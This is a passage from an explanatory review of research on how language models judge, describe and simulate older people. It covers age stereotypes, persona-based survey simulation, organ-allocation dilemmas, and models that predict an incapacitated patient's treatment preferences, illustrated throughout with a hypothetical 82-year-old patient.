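Rios-Sialer and colleagues did not compare age groups, but the models' answers are unlikely to match any of them. Bagaïni and colleagues' pooled data showed almost no relationship between age and discounting, so a model that had picked up the habits of people in their twenties or their eighties should have a *k* near 0.013. One possible reason for the difference is that the models learned from writing about money, which is full of advice to save and wait that people give more often than they follow.

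The result comes from small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and their patience changed when they reasoned step by step before answering. The smaller model became less patient and the larger one more so. In a separate test, the smaller model had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, when the money was needed within one to five years. About half the time it chose the larger sum, which would arrive too late, and its choice depended mostly on which option was listed first. Leading models such as GPT-5.4 and the Claude family got such questions right at least 95% of the time, so the small models' discount rates may not apply to them.

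Nobody seems to have checked whether models are equally patient about health. Our patient might reasonably care more about the next six months, while she can still dress herself, than about the six after that. A chatbot that valued all twelve months nearly equally would overstate the treatment's value to her, even if it had been trained on every survey of people her age.

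## How models describe and judge older people

Failing to share older people's values is a different fault from holding false beliefs about them, and a model can have either one alone. A "belief" here means a consistent pattern in a model's answers, such as overestimating how many older people are lonely. A chatbot could disagree with our 82-year-old patient about migration and still advise her well, as long as it was right about what people her age are like. It could also share most of her opinions but assume that she can't follow an explanation of her own treatment. Some models' poll answers were closer to those of younger people, but the polls could detect only a failure to share values.

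### Age and gender in pictures, text and résumés

Showing that a model generalises about age is easier than showing that the generalisation is false, which requires facts to compare it with. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) used the US census, which shows no systematic age difference between women and men at work. They examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women looked younger than men on every platform. People or software estimated many of the ages, but the gap also appeared among celebrities whose ages are public. On IMDb, a film and television database, the women were 6.5 years younger on average.

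The researchers found a similar association in text. They measured how strongly GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, associated 3,495 social roles, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", with each gender and with youth or age. The more strongly it associated a role with men, the more strongly it also associated that role with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed the same pattern. Some of these associations must be accurate, since people who chair boards tend to be older and male.

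In a more direct experiment in June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names matched for characteristics such as popularity and ethnicity. They generated 20 résumés for each combination of name and occupation, or 34,560 in total. On average, the applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger than those with men's names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience.

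The model then scored these résumés, and about 5,000 others, from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, though age accounted for only about 7% of the variation (a correlation of 0.27). With occupation and name held constant, each extra year of age added about 0.04 points, and the gain was about 0.04 points a year larger for men than for women, a difference of about 1.6 points over forty years. Older men scored highest, and young women scored higher than young men.

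A gap of 1.6 points is small, but it could decide who ranks first among similar applicants. The model may not have been judging age, because it had also written longer careers for the older applicants, and many employers would prefer those. The gap also favours older applicants, whereas the usual worry is that employers reject them. The applicants were all of working age, so we can infer little from the result about how a model would treat a woman of 82.

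The model filled in facts nobody had given it, which is the more relevant finding for our patient. In Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault criticises AI companies for relying on filters that block stereotyped material, because these can miss a bias that combines age and gender. A filter would find nothing offensive in a résumé that was eleven months short of experience, and the problem showed up only when thousands of résumés were compared.

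### Guesses about the old and the young

Dewan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Age-Bias and Stereotypes of Aging in LLMs*, tested what GPT-3.5 assumes when it lacks the facts. They gave it a standard set of short scenes, each involving an older and a younger person. In one, a 70-year-old takes a seat at the back of a concert hall while their granddaughter asks for one at the front, and the model had to say which of them has impaired hearing. In 824 of the scenes, there was not enough information to know, and the correct response was to say so. The researchers ran each question ten times and coded one answer, usually a typical one.

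In 411 of the 824 scenes, the model relied on a stereotype. Of these answers, 175 concerned technology, 104 mental or physical decline, 73 resistance to change and 56 jobs. Some answers were short stories. When asked whether a 28-year-old or a 62-year-old worked in tech, the model invented Alex, a software engineer, and Susan, a human resources manager. When asked which of two people debating same-sex marriage did not value equal rights, it wrote a dialogue in which a grandmother attached to tradition eventually offers to reconsider.

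When Dewan and colleagues made a quick check with GPT-4, the share of biased answers fell from about 49% to 17%. The test counts every guess as biased, even one that is probably right, so even the lower figure doesn't measure false beliefs. A 70-year-old is much more likely than her granddaughter to be hard of hearing. The mistake is to treat what is likely as known. A doctor who suspects that a 70-year-old patient is a little deaf can speak up and see if it helps, but if the doctor writes "deaf" in the patient's notes without asking, other people will copy the error.

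Chatbots seem to be more careful about guessing a person's gender than their age. *The Uneven Politics of AI Bias* (Belotti, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. The researchers described fictional people only by habits, such as using TikTok or making long phone calls, and asked for each person's age and gender. The chatbots often declined to give a gender, or warned about bias, but readily gave an age. They also described their own uses differently by age, with "tips" and help with creative work for younger users, and "assistance", simpler explanations and health information for older users.

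Belotti and colleagues conclude that chatbots actively avoid sexism but not ageism. However, someone's media habits are probably a better clue to their age than to their gender, so some of the difference in caution may be justified. The researchers also held only one conversation with each chatbot, in September 2024, and asking what older users need invites a generalisation. The difference between "tips" and "assistance" is harder to justify, because the help may be identical. Caution about gender can also be superficial, since GPT-4o mini gave women shorter careers when it wasn't asked about gender.

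### Warm, less capable and short of goals

Psychologists usually describe a stereotype by rating it on two scales, warmth (friendliness and trustworthiness) and competence. In November 2025, for *A comparative study of age-related stereotypes*, Hong and Choi asked GPT-4o and a chat model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to describe the personality of a person of a given age, from 10 to 90 in steps of ten. A statistical model they had trained on adjectives for warmth and competence then scored every sentence between −1 and 1.

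GPT-4o and DeepSeek both described people aged 60 and over as warmer but less competent than younger people, with fewer ambitions and goals. GPT-4o tended to call them "accepting" and "tolerant", but also "cautious" and "vulnerable". DeepSeek's descriptions varied more and made older people less sociable, with words like "quiet". According to Herald Business' *KAIST professor Choi Moon-jung's team quantifies AI's hidden age bias*, the same team had earlier analysed 900 GPT-4o descriptions and found that they fell into three broad stages of life, with everyone aged 60 and over in the last.

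Parts of that portrait have some basis. Achievement matters somewhat less to older people in Schwartz's data, but age explains little of the difference between individuals. "Fewer goals" is also a stronger claim than "less ambitious". Carstensen's theory is that people's goals change, rather than run out, as they have less time left. Most of the frail people Etkind and colleagues questioned still cared about staying independent and out of hospital. A model that connects goals with careers may fail to classify those aims as goals.

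This could distort what a model learns about an older user's values, although no study seems to have tested it, so the following is an inference. A model that works out what someone wants from an ambiguous remark has to combine the remark with what it expects of such people. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to do this:

odds after the remark = odds before the remark × how much likelier the remark is if the goal exists

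Suppose each of two women, aged 42 and 82, mentions that she still has her mother's letters to go through. This might be a project she cares about or just a chore. Suppose also that people with a project they want to finish are three times as likely to make the remark as people without one. If the model estimates that 60% of 42-year-olds have such a project, the remark raises the odds that the younger woman has one from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of 82%. If it estimates that only 20% of 82-year-olds have one, the odds for the older woman rise from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 43%. The model would therefore infer a goal from the younger woman's remark but probably not from the older woman's.

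Using age in this way is reasonable if the expectations are accurate, but if 60% of 82-year-olds also have such projects, the model will keep missing them. That mistake could affect the advice our patient gets. Someone who wants to finish the letters has reason to want more months and to ask whether she could still read and write during them.

More evidence can correct a bad initial estimate. Three separate remarks of the same strength would raise the probability for the 82-year-old to 87%. But she may not get the chance to make them, because a model that expects her to have few goals may not ask about any. Warm stereotypes could also do harm. If she says she doesn't want to be any trouble, a model that expects older people to be accepting might think she is declining treatment, when a question would have shown that she was worried about her daughter.

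In the nearest published example, Dewan and colleagues warn that a system that assumes older people are forgetful might send frequent reminders without checking how often people want them. Researchers could test for such age-based assumptions by interviewing people about their lives and asking them to list their goals. They could then give a model the same transcripts with the stated age changed, ask it to list the speaker's goals, and see whether raising the age made it miss goals the speaker had listed.

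### Whether medical summaries keep patients' ages

A model can also make mistakes about older people by losing track of which evidence applies to them. If it summarises a set of trials without mentioning that most participants were in their fifties, a patient in their eighties may get advice suited to someone 30 years younger.

In *LLMs Do Not See Age*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) checked for this using 44 published reviews of medical research, which drew on about 1,200 studies. Each review covered only children, only adults under 60, or only people aged 60 and over. Three models summarised the studies behind each review, and the researchers counted how many of the age descriptions in the published review also appeared in the model's summary. The table shows the average share of age descriptions each model kept when the instructions did not mention age.

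| Model | Children | Adults under 60 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 84% | 81% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97% | 78% | 98% |
| Longformer | 91% | 45% | 95% |

Despite the paper's title, all three models kept the ages of older people best. Perhaps writers of medical studies treat younger adults as the normal case and mention their age only in passing, but mention age throughout studies of older people. Telling the models which age group the studies covered did not reliably help. With this information, GPT-4.1 nano's share fell from 92% to 85% for older people and from 81% to 62% for younger adults.

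Each group had only 14 or 15 reviews, so some of these differences may come from the reviews' topics. The models were also small or old. Aghaebe and colleagues measured whether summaries keep descriptions of age. Keeping them is necessary for good advice but far from enough, because a summary can correctly say "older adults" even when nobody in the trials was over 75 or needed help washing.

### Choosing whom to save

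When helping one person means not helping another, a model's judgment of older people could harm them more than a condescending answer would. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked nine models which of two patients should receive a single kidney, using questions that earlier researchers had put to people. When the patients differed only in age, most people chose the younger one, and overall the models did too.

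The models disagreed more about how much age should count. In a second experiment, the patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 human respondents generally gave age more weight than drinking, but they would sometimes choose the older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of drinking or cancer history. Many of the other models gave drinking more weight than age, so they would favour a 70-year-old who rarely drank over a 30-year-old who drank heavily.

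A model can also disadvantage older people without considering age. Dickerson and colleagues found that, in scenarios that divided human respondents, models gave more weight than people did to the number of years a transplant would add, while people cared more about how long a patient had been waiting. Older patients usually have fewer years to gain. The models' answers also showed less disagreement than people's. In the simpler questions, about 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when they could.

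Newer models do sometimes leave the decision to chance. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models on kidney-allocation cases in which one patient's behaviour, such as smoking or heavy drinking, might have contributed to the illness. The models held patients about as responsible as people did (averages of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5). But most people gave the kidney to the patient with the healthier history, whereas the models usually chose at random and judged it unfair to do otherwise. The study varied how much patients were to blame, not their age, so models may still choose by age. Patients aren't to blame for their age, but it does affect how long a transplant is likely to help.

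Rescue dilemmas give different results. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid killing someone. People tended to spare the young. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) analyzed these decisions and found that being old counted against a character much more than being a middle-aged adult did, and that children lost some of their advantage when crossing illegally. Yet *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) reports that all but one of the models it tested seemed to ignore a character's age.

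Larger models come closer to human choices overall. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of models and measured how much each of nine factors, including age, changed their decisions. If *m* is a factor's effect on the model's choices and *h* its effect on people's, the distance between them is

D = √Σ(*m* − *h*)²

where the sum runs over the nine factors. A model with ten times as many parameters was about 21% closer to people on average. But a single distance says little about age. A model that matched people on eight factors and was 0.5 off on age would have a distance of 0.5. It would count as closer to people than a model that was 0.2 off on every factor, which would have a distance of 0.6.

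It also isn't clear that models should match people here. Preferring to save a child over an 82-year-old is a value judgment, not a false belief about 82-year-olds, and many of them may agree with it. Takemoto and Dickerson et al. each compared models with pooled respondents of all ages, so a model could match them well and still misrepresent what older people think.

The closest evidence on older respondents comes from *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), which asked younger and older people whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five. About 65% accepted it when this meant switching a runaway trolley to another track, and 27% when it meant pushing someone off a footbridge. The two age groups did not differ significantly on either question. However, the dilemmas were about how many people would die, not how old they were, so respondents did not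 have to favour one age group over another. An 82-year-old who wants a younger patient to get a kidney is choosing against her own interest, while a 30-year-old who wants the same is favouring people like herself.

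## Whether models can answer as an older person would

Most of those tests compared models with people of all ages. To study how models represent older people, researchers usually use one of two methods. In age-specified simulation, or role-play, they tell the model to answer a survey as a person of a stated age, and repeat this to produce a group of simulated respondents. In direct estimation, they ask the model how answers are distributed among people of that age. Our patient's daughter could tell a chatbot to pretend to be a woman of 82 and ask whether it would accept the treatment, or she could ask what share of women that age accept it.

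### Why a matching average proves little

Comparing a simulated group's average with the real group's can fail to show that a model ignores age. Suppose young people average 5 on some scale and older people average 4. A model that answers 4.5 for everybody will be off by only half a point for each group. The problem shows up in the difference between the two groups, which is 1 for real people and 0 for the model.

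A model can also match a published average without simulating anyone. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, gave models 500 personas, each with four demographic facts, and had them answer select-all-that-apply questions. The simulated panels missed the published percentages by 12.4 points on average. When Doudkin asked the same models for the percentages directly, without personas, the average error was 6.3 points, and this method was more accurate in all nine comparisons. The panels also left out some common experiences entirely. Two of five models produced no American who had visited an emergency room, although 22% of real respondents had. For three narrow demographic groups with no published results, neither method was more accurate than repeating the national figures.

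The difference between groups can mislead too. If *e* is how far the model's average for a group is above or below the real one, then

error in the gap = *e*(older) − *e*(younger)

A model that overestimates loneliness by a full point in both groups still gets the gap between them exactly right, so researchers need to check each group's average as well as the gap.

### Loneliness in four countries

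*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, from October 2026, checks both. It uses a 2022 survey that asked people how often they lacked companionship, felt left out and felt isolated. Each answer scores 1 ("hardly ever or never"), 2 ("some of the time") or 3 ("often"), so totals run from 3 to 9. The main comparison covers 1,720 people in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, aged either 18 to 34 or at least 65. The younger group was lonelier in all four countries.

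The researchers tested Mistral Small 4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model played a younger adult, an older adult and an adult of unstated age, and also directly estimated the distribution of scores in both age groups. Each model did these five tasks in three wordings for four countries, with 50 draws per combination, for a total of 9,000 draws across the three models. The table shows the older group's average minus the younger group's, so a negative number means the younger group is lonelier.

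| | France | Italy | Poland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −1.00 | −0.89 | −1.10 | −1.30 |
| Mistral, role-play | 0.93 | 1.23 | 1.37 | 0.03 |
| Mistral, direct | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek, role-play | −0.93 | −0.86 | −0.63 | −0.74 |
| DeepSeek, direct | −0.37 | −0.31 | −0.41 | −0.23 |
| Terra, role-play | −0.23 | 0.65 | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| Terra, direct | −0.95 | −0.85 | −0.59 | −0.69 |

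In role-play, Mistral clearly reversed the survey's age pattern in loneliness in three countries, and Terra reversed it in two. This was mainly because the older people they played were 0.6 to 2 points too lonely, while the younger adults were within about half a point of the survey. Mistral's averages were less accurate in all four countries when the prompt stated ages. This fits the 2024 finding that naming an age group in the prompt often brought ChatGPT's answers no closer to that group's.

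The French averages show where the errors came from. (The gaps come from unrounded averages, so some are out by 0.01.)

| France | Aged 18–34 | Aged 65 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.05 | 4.06 | −1.00 |
| Terra, role-play | 5.43 | 5.19 | −0.23 |
| Terra, direct | 4.95 | 3.99 | −0.95 |
| DeepSeek, role-play | 4.34 | 3.40 | −0.93 |
| DeepSeek, direct | 4.48 | 4.11 | −0.37 |

When Terra played French adults, the younger ones scored 0.38 too high and the older ones 1.13 too high, which removed about three quarters of the real gap between them. When Terra estimated the scores directly, both averages were within 0.1 of the survey. In DeepSeek's role-play, younger adults scored 0.71 too low and older adults 0.66 too low, so the gap was almost right even though both averages were wrong. In its direct estimates, the gap was off by 0.62, but the averages were less than half as far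 from the real ones as in the role-play.

Terra's −0.23 averages quite different results. The gap was 0.50 when the prompt said to answer the survey "as one adult" and −0.82 when it said to "take the perspective of one adult". The French result also depends on which sample the models are compared with. In a second sample, recruited from online consumer panels, the French gap was only −0.52, which is closer to Terra's role-play result than to its direct estimate. The main sample is probably the better standard, because its recruiters used random sampling and interviewed people without internet access by phone. Of the 12 comparisons between role-play and direct estimation, only two, both in France, came out differently with the second sample.

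Direct estimation may also have had an unfair advantage, because the survey was already a few years old and a model might have read its results and repeated them. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, but leaving it on may not have improved the role-play. *Beyond Averages* (2026) tested models on a 2010 experiment about buying instant noodles in Korea and found that prompting them to reason made the spread of their answers less like people's.

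Loneliness is a feeling, not a value, so a model that overestimates how lonely older people are could still correctly estimate how much they value independence. The three models were also not the strongest available.

### What stronger models can estimate

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on hundreds of survey questions. They express a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people one would have to poll to do equally well:

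*r* = *V* / *G*

*G* is the model's average squared error, and *V* measures how much people's answers vary (0.48 for a question that splits them 60 to 40). On 961 questions about whole populations, Claude Fable 5.2's direct estimates were as accurate as a sample of 23 people, and a panel of 16 personas played by the same model was as accurate as a sample of 22. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 20 and 16. The strongest model lost very little accuracy by playing individuals, though this comparison did not involve age groups.

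Bang and colleagues also asked models to estimate directly how 20 groups of Americans, defined by characteristics such as age, education and party, had answered 246 recent poll questions. The models were trained before the polls took place, so they could not have memorised the results. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as polling 27 members of the group, which gives a typical error of about 9 percentage points on a question that splits people 60 to 40. When the prompt included the real result for the whole population, the estimates were as accurate as polling 163 members, with a typical error of about 4 points.

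Much of that improvement came from taking the real overall result and adding the model's estimate of how the group differed from everyone else in the poll, which was worth 116 people. The model estimated differences much better than levels because it tended to make the same mistake about the group and the whole population. This is encouraging for age, but the paper gives no separate figures for age groups, and differences between political parties may be easier to estimate. The paper also gives a reason not to check one chatbot's answer against another's. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

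### Older personas and financial risk

Attitudes to risk are closer to values than loneliness is. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, descriptions of 400 fictional people. Each model first classified every person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Then, answering as each person, it divided $10 between shares and US government bonds.

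| Age of persona | Llama: risk-averse | Llama: put in shares | OLMo: risk-averse | OLMo: put in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 54% | $6.51 | 49% | $6.97 |
| 30–40 | 53% | $5.84 | 47% | $6.99 |
| 40–50 | 59% | $6.23 | 51% | $6.87 |
| 50–60 | 72% | $4.31 | 65% | $6.40 |

Nobody in the study was older than 60, so it provides little evidence about people of our patient's age. Another model wrote the descriptions, which include jobs, hobbies and politics. If that model described people in their fifties as having pensions to protect, Llama and OLMo may have been responding to the pensions rather than to age.

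In a third task, the models chose between gambles and certain sums, such as a 30% chance of $200 and a 70% chance of $100 against a guaranteed $126. The difference between age groups disappeared. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because they expected older people to be more cautious, but the human evidence is mixed. Older people describe themselves as more cautious, and the models' labels resemble these self-descriptions. However, pooled results from money tasks show almost no relationship between age and caution, which is similar to how the models gambled.

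The gambles are weak evidence that the models can answer as an older person would, though. Liu and colleagues estimated how heavily losses counted compared with gains, and for Llama the figure was between 0.37 and 0.57 in every age group. Llama gave a loss about half the weight of an equal gain, whereas people usually give losses more weight. It seems to have made much the same odd choices whichever persona it was given.

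Liu and colleagues then tried to correct this with further training that rewarded statements matching a persona's attitude to risk. But they took those attitudes from a model's own answers in the classification task. If those answers exaggerate how cautious older people are, the training will make the model reproduce the exaggeration more reliably.

Answers from real older people are a better standard. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) used a large European survey of people over 50. They gave a small model, Qwen3 14B, facts about individual respondents in France, Germany and Spain, and had it predict each person's answer to a question it had not seen. When the model had only seven facts, such as age, country and income, the simulated respondents were less averse to financial risk than the real ones had said they were, so the error ran opposite to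 the stereotype of cautious old people. A likely reason is that the model gave too few of the common answers and too many of the rare ones, which would make any very cautious group look bolder. The simulated respondents were also too optimistic about how long they would live, and nearly all of them got a compound-interest question right.

Adding about 175 of the person's other survey answers usually helped. When the question was how often people needed help reading medical instructions, 67% of the answers simulated from seven facts per person would have had to change to match the real distribution of answers, compared with only 15% of those simulated from the fuller record. The extra answers made no real difference on whether people had recently felt sad or depressed (29% and 31%).

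A description that says only "a woman of 82" leaves the model to fill in nearly everything else, and whether extra detail helps depends on its source. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) built personas from film reviews, shopping histories and unrelated surveys, and these rarely did better than a single stated fact such as age. Personas built from people's other answers to the same survey did better.

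### Elder-Sim and the value of consistency

Some developers want simulated older people for training clinicians and trying out treatments. *Elder-Sim*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes a platform built in China for these purposes. Each simulated person has a profile covering age, family, health and five personality traits scored from 1 to 5. The example is a 72-year-old widower and retired teacher who lives alone. His profile includes rules that he speaks slowly, holds traditional values, avoids emotional subjects and distrusts modern technology. A table of roles describes older adults as typically low in extraversion and high in neuroticism, meaning reserved and anxious.

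Wang and colleagues then added three components in turn:

- A memory of past events and conversations.
- A diagram from cognitive therapy that links a person's history to beliefs, such as "I am helpless", and then to thoughts, feelings and behaviour.
- Further training on 19,717 examples made from a national survey of older Chinese people.

To test the platform, they put three simulated older adults and three simulated health workers through ten situations, including one about end-of-life planning, five times each. They scored the personality each response expressed and calculated Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of whether several scores for the same trait agree:

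α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − Σ*s*ᵢ² / *s*²)

Here *k* is the number of scores, *s*ᵢ² is the variance of each score, and *s*² is the variance of their total. Alpha rose from 0.70 with only a profile to 0.94 with all three components. Agreement between repeated runs rose from 0.86 to 0.96, and the simulated people became easier to tell apart.

Everything in that formula comes from the simulated people's responses. None of these tests used living older people as the standard, although the training examples included real people's survey answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the simulations against older adults' behaviour or clinicians' judgments. Consistency is useful because a simulated patient who changes personality every session would be no good for training, but a caricature can be consistent too. If the widower distrusts technology in all fifty responses, that raises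 his score whether or not most retired 72-year-old teachers distrust it.

Simulated people can be judged against an outside standard. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, compared 300 simulated employees with published findings about real ones over six working days. Most of the 34 models analysed got the direction of known relationships right, such as the one between personality and engagement at work, but they did not reproduce how people's scores are distributed. Elder-Sim's developers could run a similar test by setting aside some of the older people in the Chinese survey, building simulations from half of each person's answers, and trying to predict the rest.

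### One typical older person

Terra's direct estimates for people aged 65 and over were within about 0.1 points of the survey in all four countries. But when it played older people in Italy and Poland, its answers were about 1.8 points too high. Terra seems to have had roughly the right statistics about older people but not used them in the role-play, much as models rate words well but leave out feelings when they list what comes to mind. Mistral differs because its direct estimates, like its role-played answers, showed almost no age gap.

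The models may have gone wrong by simulating nearly the same person again and again. Terra's older Italians and Poles averaged 5.98 and 6.00, and Mistral's older French and Italians averaged 6.02 and 6.03, all at or near the 6 that comes from answering "some of the time" to all three questions. DeepSeek's older French people averaged 3.40, close to the 3 that comes from answering "hardly ever or never" each time. This explanation is a guess, because the study doesn't report how much the scores varied.

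Stereotypes could affect which older person a model plays even when its statistics about the group are right. Suppose it has learned, correctly, that 60% of older people score 3 and 40% score 6. If asked for the distribution, it will give one with an average of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.2. When asked to answer as one older person, it has to choose which kind to play. If it always plays the most common kind, its average score will be 3, and if it always plays the kind that appears most in stories about old age, its average may be 6.

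The loneliness study says its design can't show whether a stereotype caused the errors, and DeepSeek's cheerful older people don't fit the usual stereotype. It suggests changing how the prompt describes a person's age while keeping the model the same. The answer format may also matter, because role-play asked for three definite answers and direct estimation asked for proportions. In Doudkin's study, personas that gave a probability for each option, adjusted where a question limited the number of choices, had an average error of 5.3 points, slightly better than the direct estimates. Having to commit to one answer may therefore cause more error than playing a person.

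Our patient's daughter would probably be safer asking a chatbot how 82-year-old women are split on the treatment than asking it to answer as one of them. She would at least learn that they disagree, which a single simulated answer would not show her.

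## Predicting what an individual patient would choose

Suppose our 82-year-old patient has a stroke before deciding about the treatment and can no longer understand the question. Her daughter becomes her surrogate, the person who decides on her behalf, and the doctors ask her to choose what her mother would have chosen. The daughter has a body and has known her mother all her life, but she has never been 82 or had heart failure. She has to guess, as a model would, so her guesses are a fair standard for judging a model's.

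### How well relatives guess

Researchers can't ask unconscious patients what they want, so they test surrogates on imagined situations. For example, a patient who can still make decisions says whether she would want resuscitation if a stroke had left her in a coma for months, and her surrogate separately predicts her answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their systematic review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had picked did no better than the next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes didn't improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors did even worse than surrogates.

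Some later papers describe surrogates as less accurate than the review found. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, write that surrogates' accuracy "seems to hover around chance", although they cite the same review. Chance accuracy on a yes-or-no question is 50%, so the review doesn't support that description. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, say that surrogates are wrong in a third to a half of cases, but only the lower figure matches the review.

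But a coin toss is a low standard, because if 70% of patients would decline some treatment, predicting "decline" for everybody would be right 70% of the time. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule of roughly this kind, based on what most Americans say they want. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate. In the same scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. Shalowitz and colleagues think these scenarios were easier than the ones they had to leave out. If so, surrogates were right less than 68% of the time on the rest, and "around chance" may be roughly accurate for the hardest decisions.

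The rule used no information about the individual patient, yet it predicted choices as well as relatives, who had often shared the patient's life. Relatives may still know something useful, because they and the rule could have been right about different patients. But the result makes it hard to argue that predicting these choices requires having a body or knowing the patient for a long time.

The rule wouldn't help much with our patient's choice. It predicts that she would accept the treatment because she could still reason and talk afterward, but most of the seriously ill people in the 2002 study would refuse a treatment that left them with severe functional impairment. Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge that patients may want better odds when the likely outcome includes a serious disability.

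Relatives may mispredict a patient's choice partly because they substitute their own wishes for the patient's. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 6,000 people read about an unconscious 85-year-old and said whether the surrogate should choose life-sustaining treatment. Those who would want it for themselves recommended it more often. Respondents also recommended it less often if the patient had dementia (21.5% against 39.8%). The gap was still 18.6 percentage points when the patient had requested the treatment in an advance directive, a document with instructions for future care. The case was hypothetical, so the study doesn't show how often real relatives do the same.

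### A predictor based on other people, and one based on the patient

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor, a more detailed version of the rule. Researchers would survey many people about their age, sex, religion, health, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatments they would want in various situations. When a patient could no longer decide, a doctor would enter her characteristics and condition, and the predictor would estimate the probability that she would want a given treatment. In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler (2026) describe three roles that Rid and Wendler had in mind for the prediction. It could be something for doctors and relatives to discuss, a default that the surrogate could overrule, or a stronger default that would stand unless there was a compelling reason to think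 it conflicted with the patient's values.

Critics objected that such a prediction would rest on facts about other people and ignore the patient's own reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised version, a language model with extra training on material by or about one person. The material could include:

- emails, blog posts and social media posts
- health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors
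- answers to questions about imagined treatments
- choices in games designed to reveal what the person would give up for what
- relatives' views of what the person would want

Developers could give the medical material more weight by repeating it more often in training than, say, a shopping history. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how she would want others to make the decision (including how much say her family should have), and how strong and certain those preferences were.

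Earp and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The population version might show that most women like her would not, while the personalised version might predict from her own writing that she probably would.

Our patient's emails might not help much, because she could have written thousands without mentioning resuscitation or what it would be like to need a carer. A model would probably learn much more from her answers to direct questions, but somebody would have to ask them while she could still answer.

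### What the tests have found

Nobody appears to have tested the personalised version on real patients who have lost the ability to decide. In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. Another project, at Harborview hospital in Seattle, was still conceptual when *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* described it. The project's leader hopes to predict patients' preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time, about as often as surrogates already do.

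The closest tests use either people who can still answer or simulated patients. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) predicted whether Swiss survey participants would want to be resuscitated. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues had GPT-4 predict choices between cancer treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. The same group gave GPT-4 choices between donor kidneys in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026). Dickerson and colleagues tried to predict a related choice, which of two patients an individual would say should get a kidney.

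| Whose choices | Information about the person | Accuracy | Comparison with relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,811 Swiss adults | Survey answers | Up to 70.6% | Better than their partners |
| 50 synthetic cancer patients | 28 earlier choices | 70.5% | None |
| 605 synthetic kidney patients | 1 to 5 earlier choices | 75.5% to 80.0% | None |
| People judging who gets a kidney | 20 earlier choices | 82.4% for a small purpose-built model, with little or no gain for language models | None |

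The Swiss study is the most informative because it compared models' predictions with relatives' guesses about the same people. The participants were all over 50, according to TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts, another on information likely to be in a health record, and a third on fuller information about personal preferences. All three predicted participants' choices more accurately than their partners did. They were ordinary machine-learning models rather than language models, and they learned from many people's survey answers rather than one person's writing. The result is therefore closer to Rid and Wendler's proposal than to that of Earp and colleagues, who call it a preliminary prototype of something like their own.

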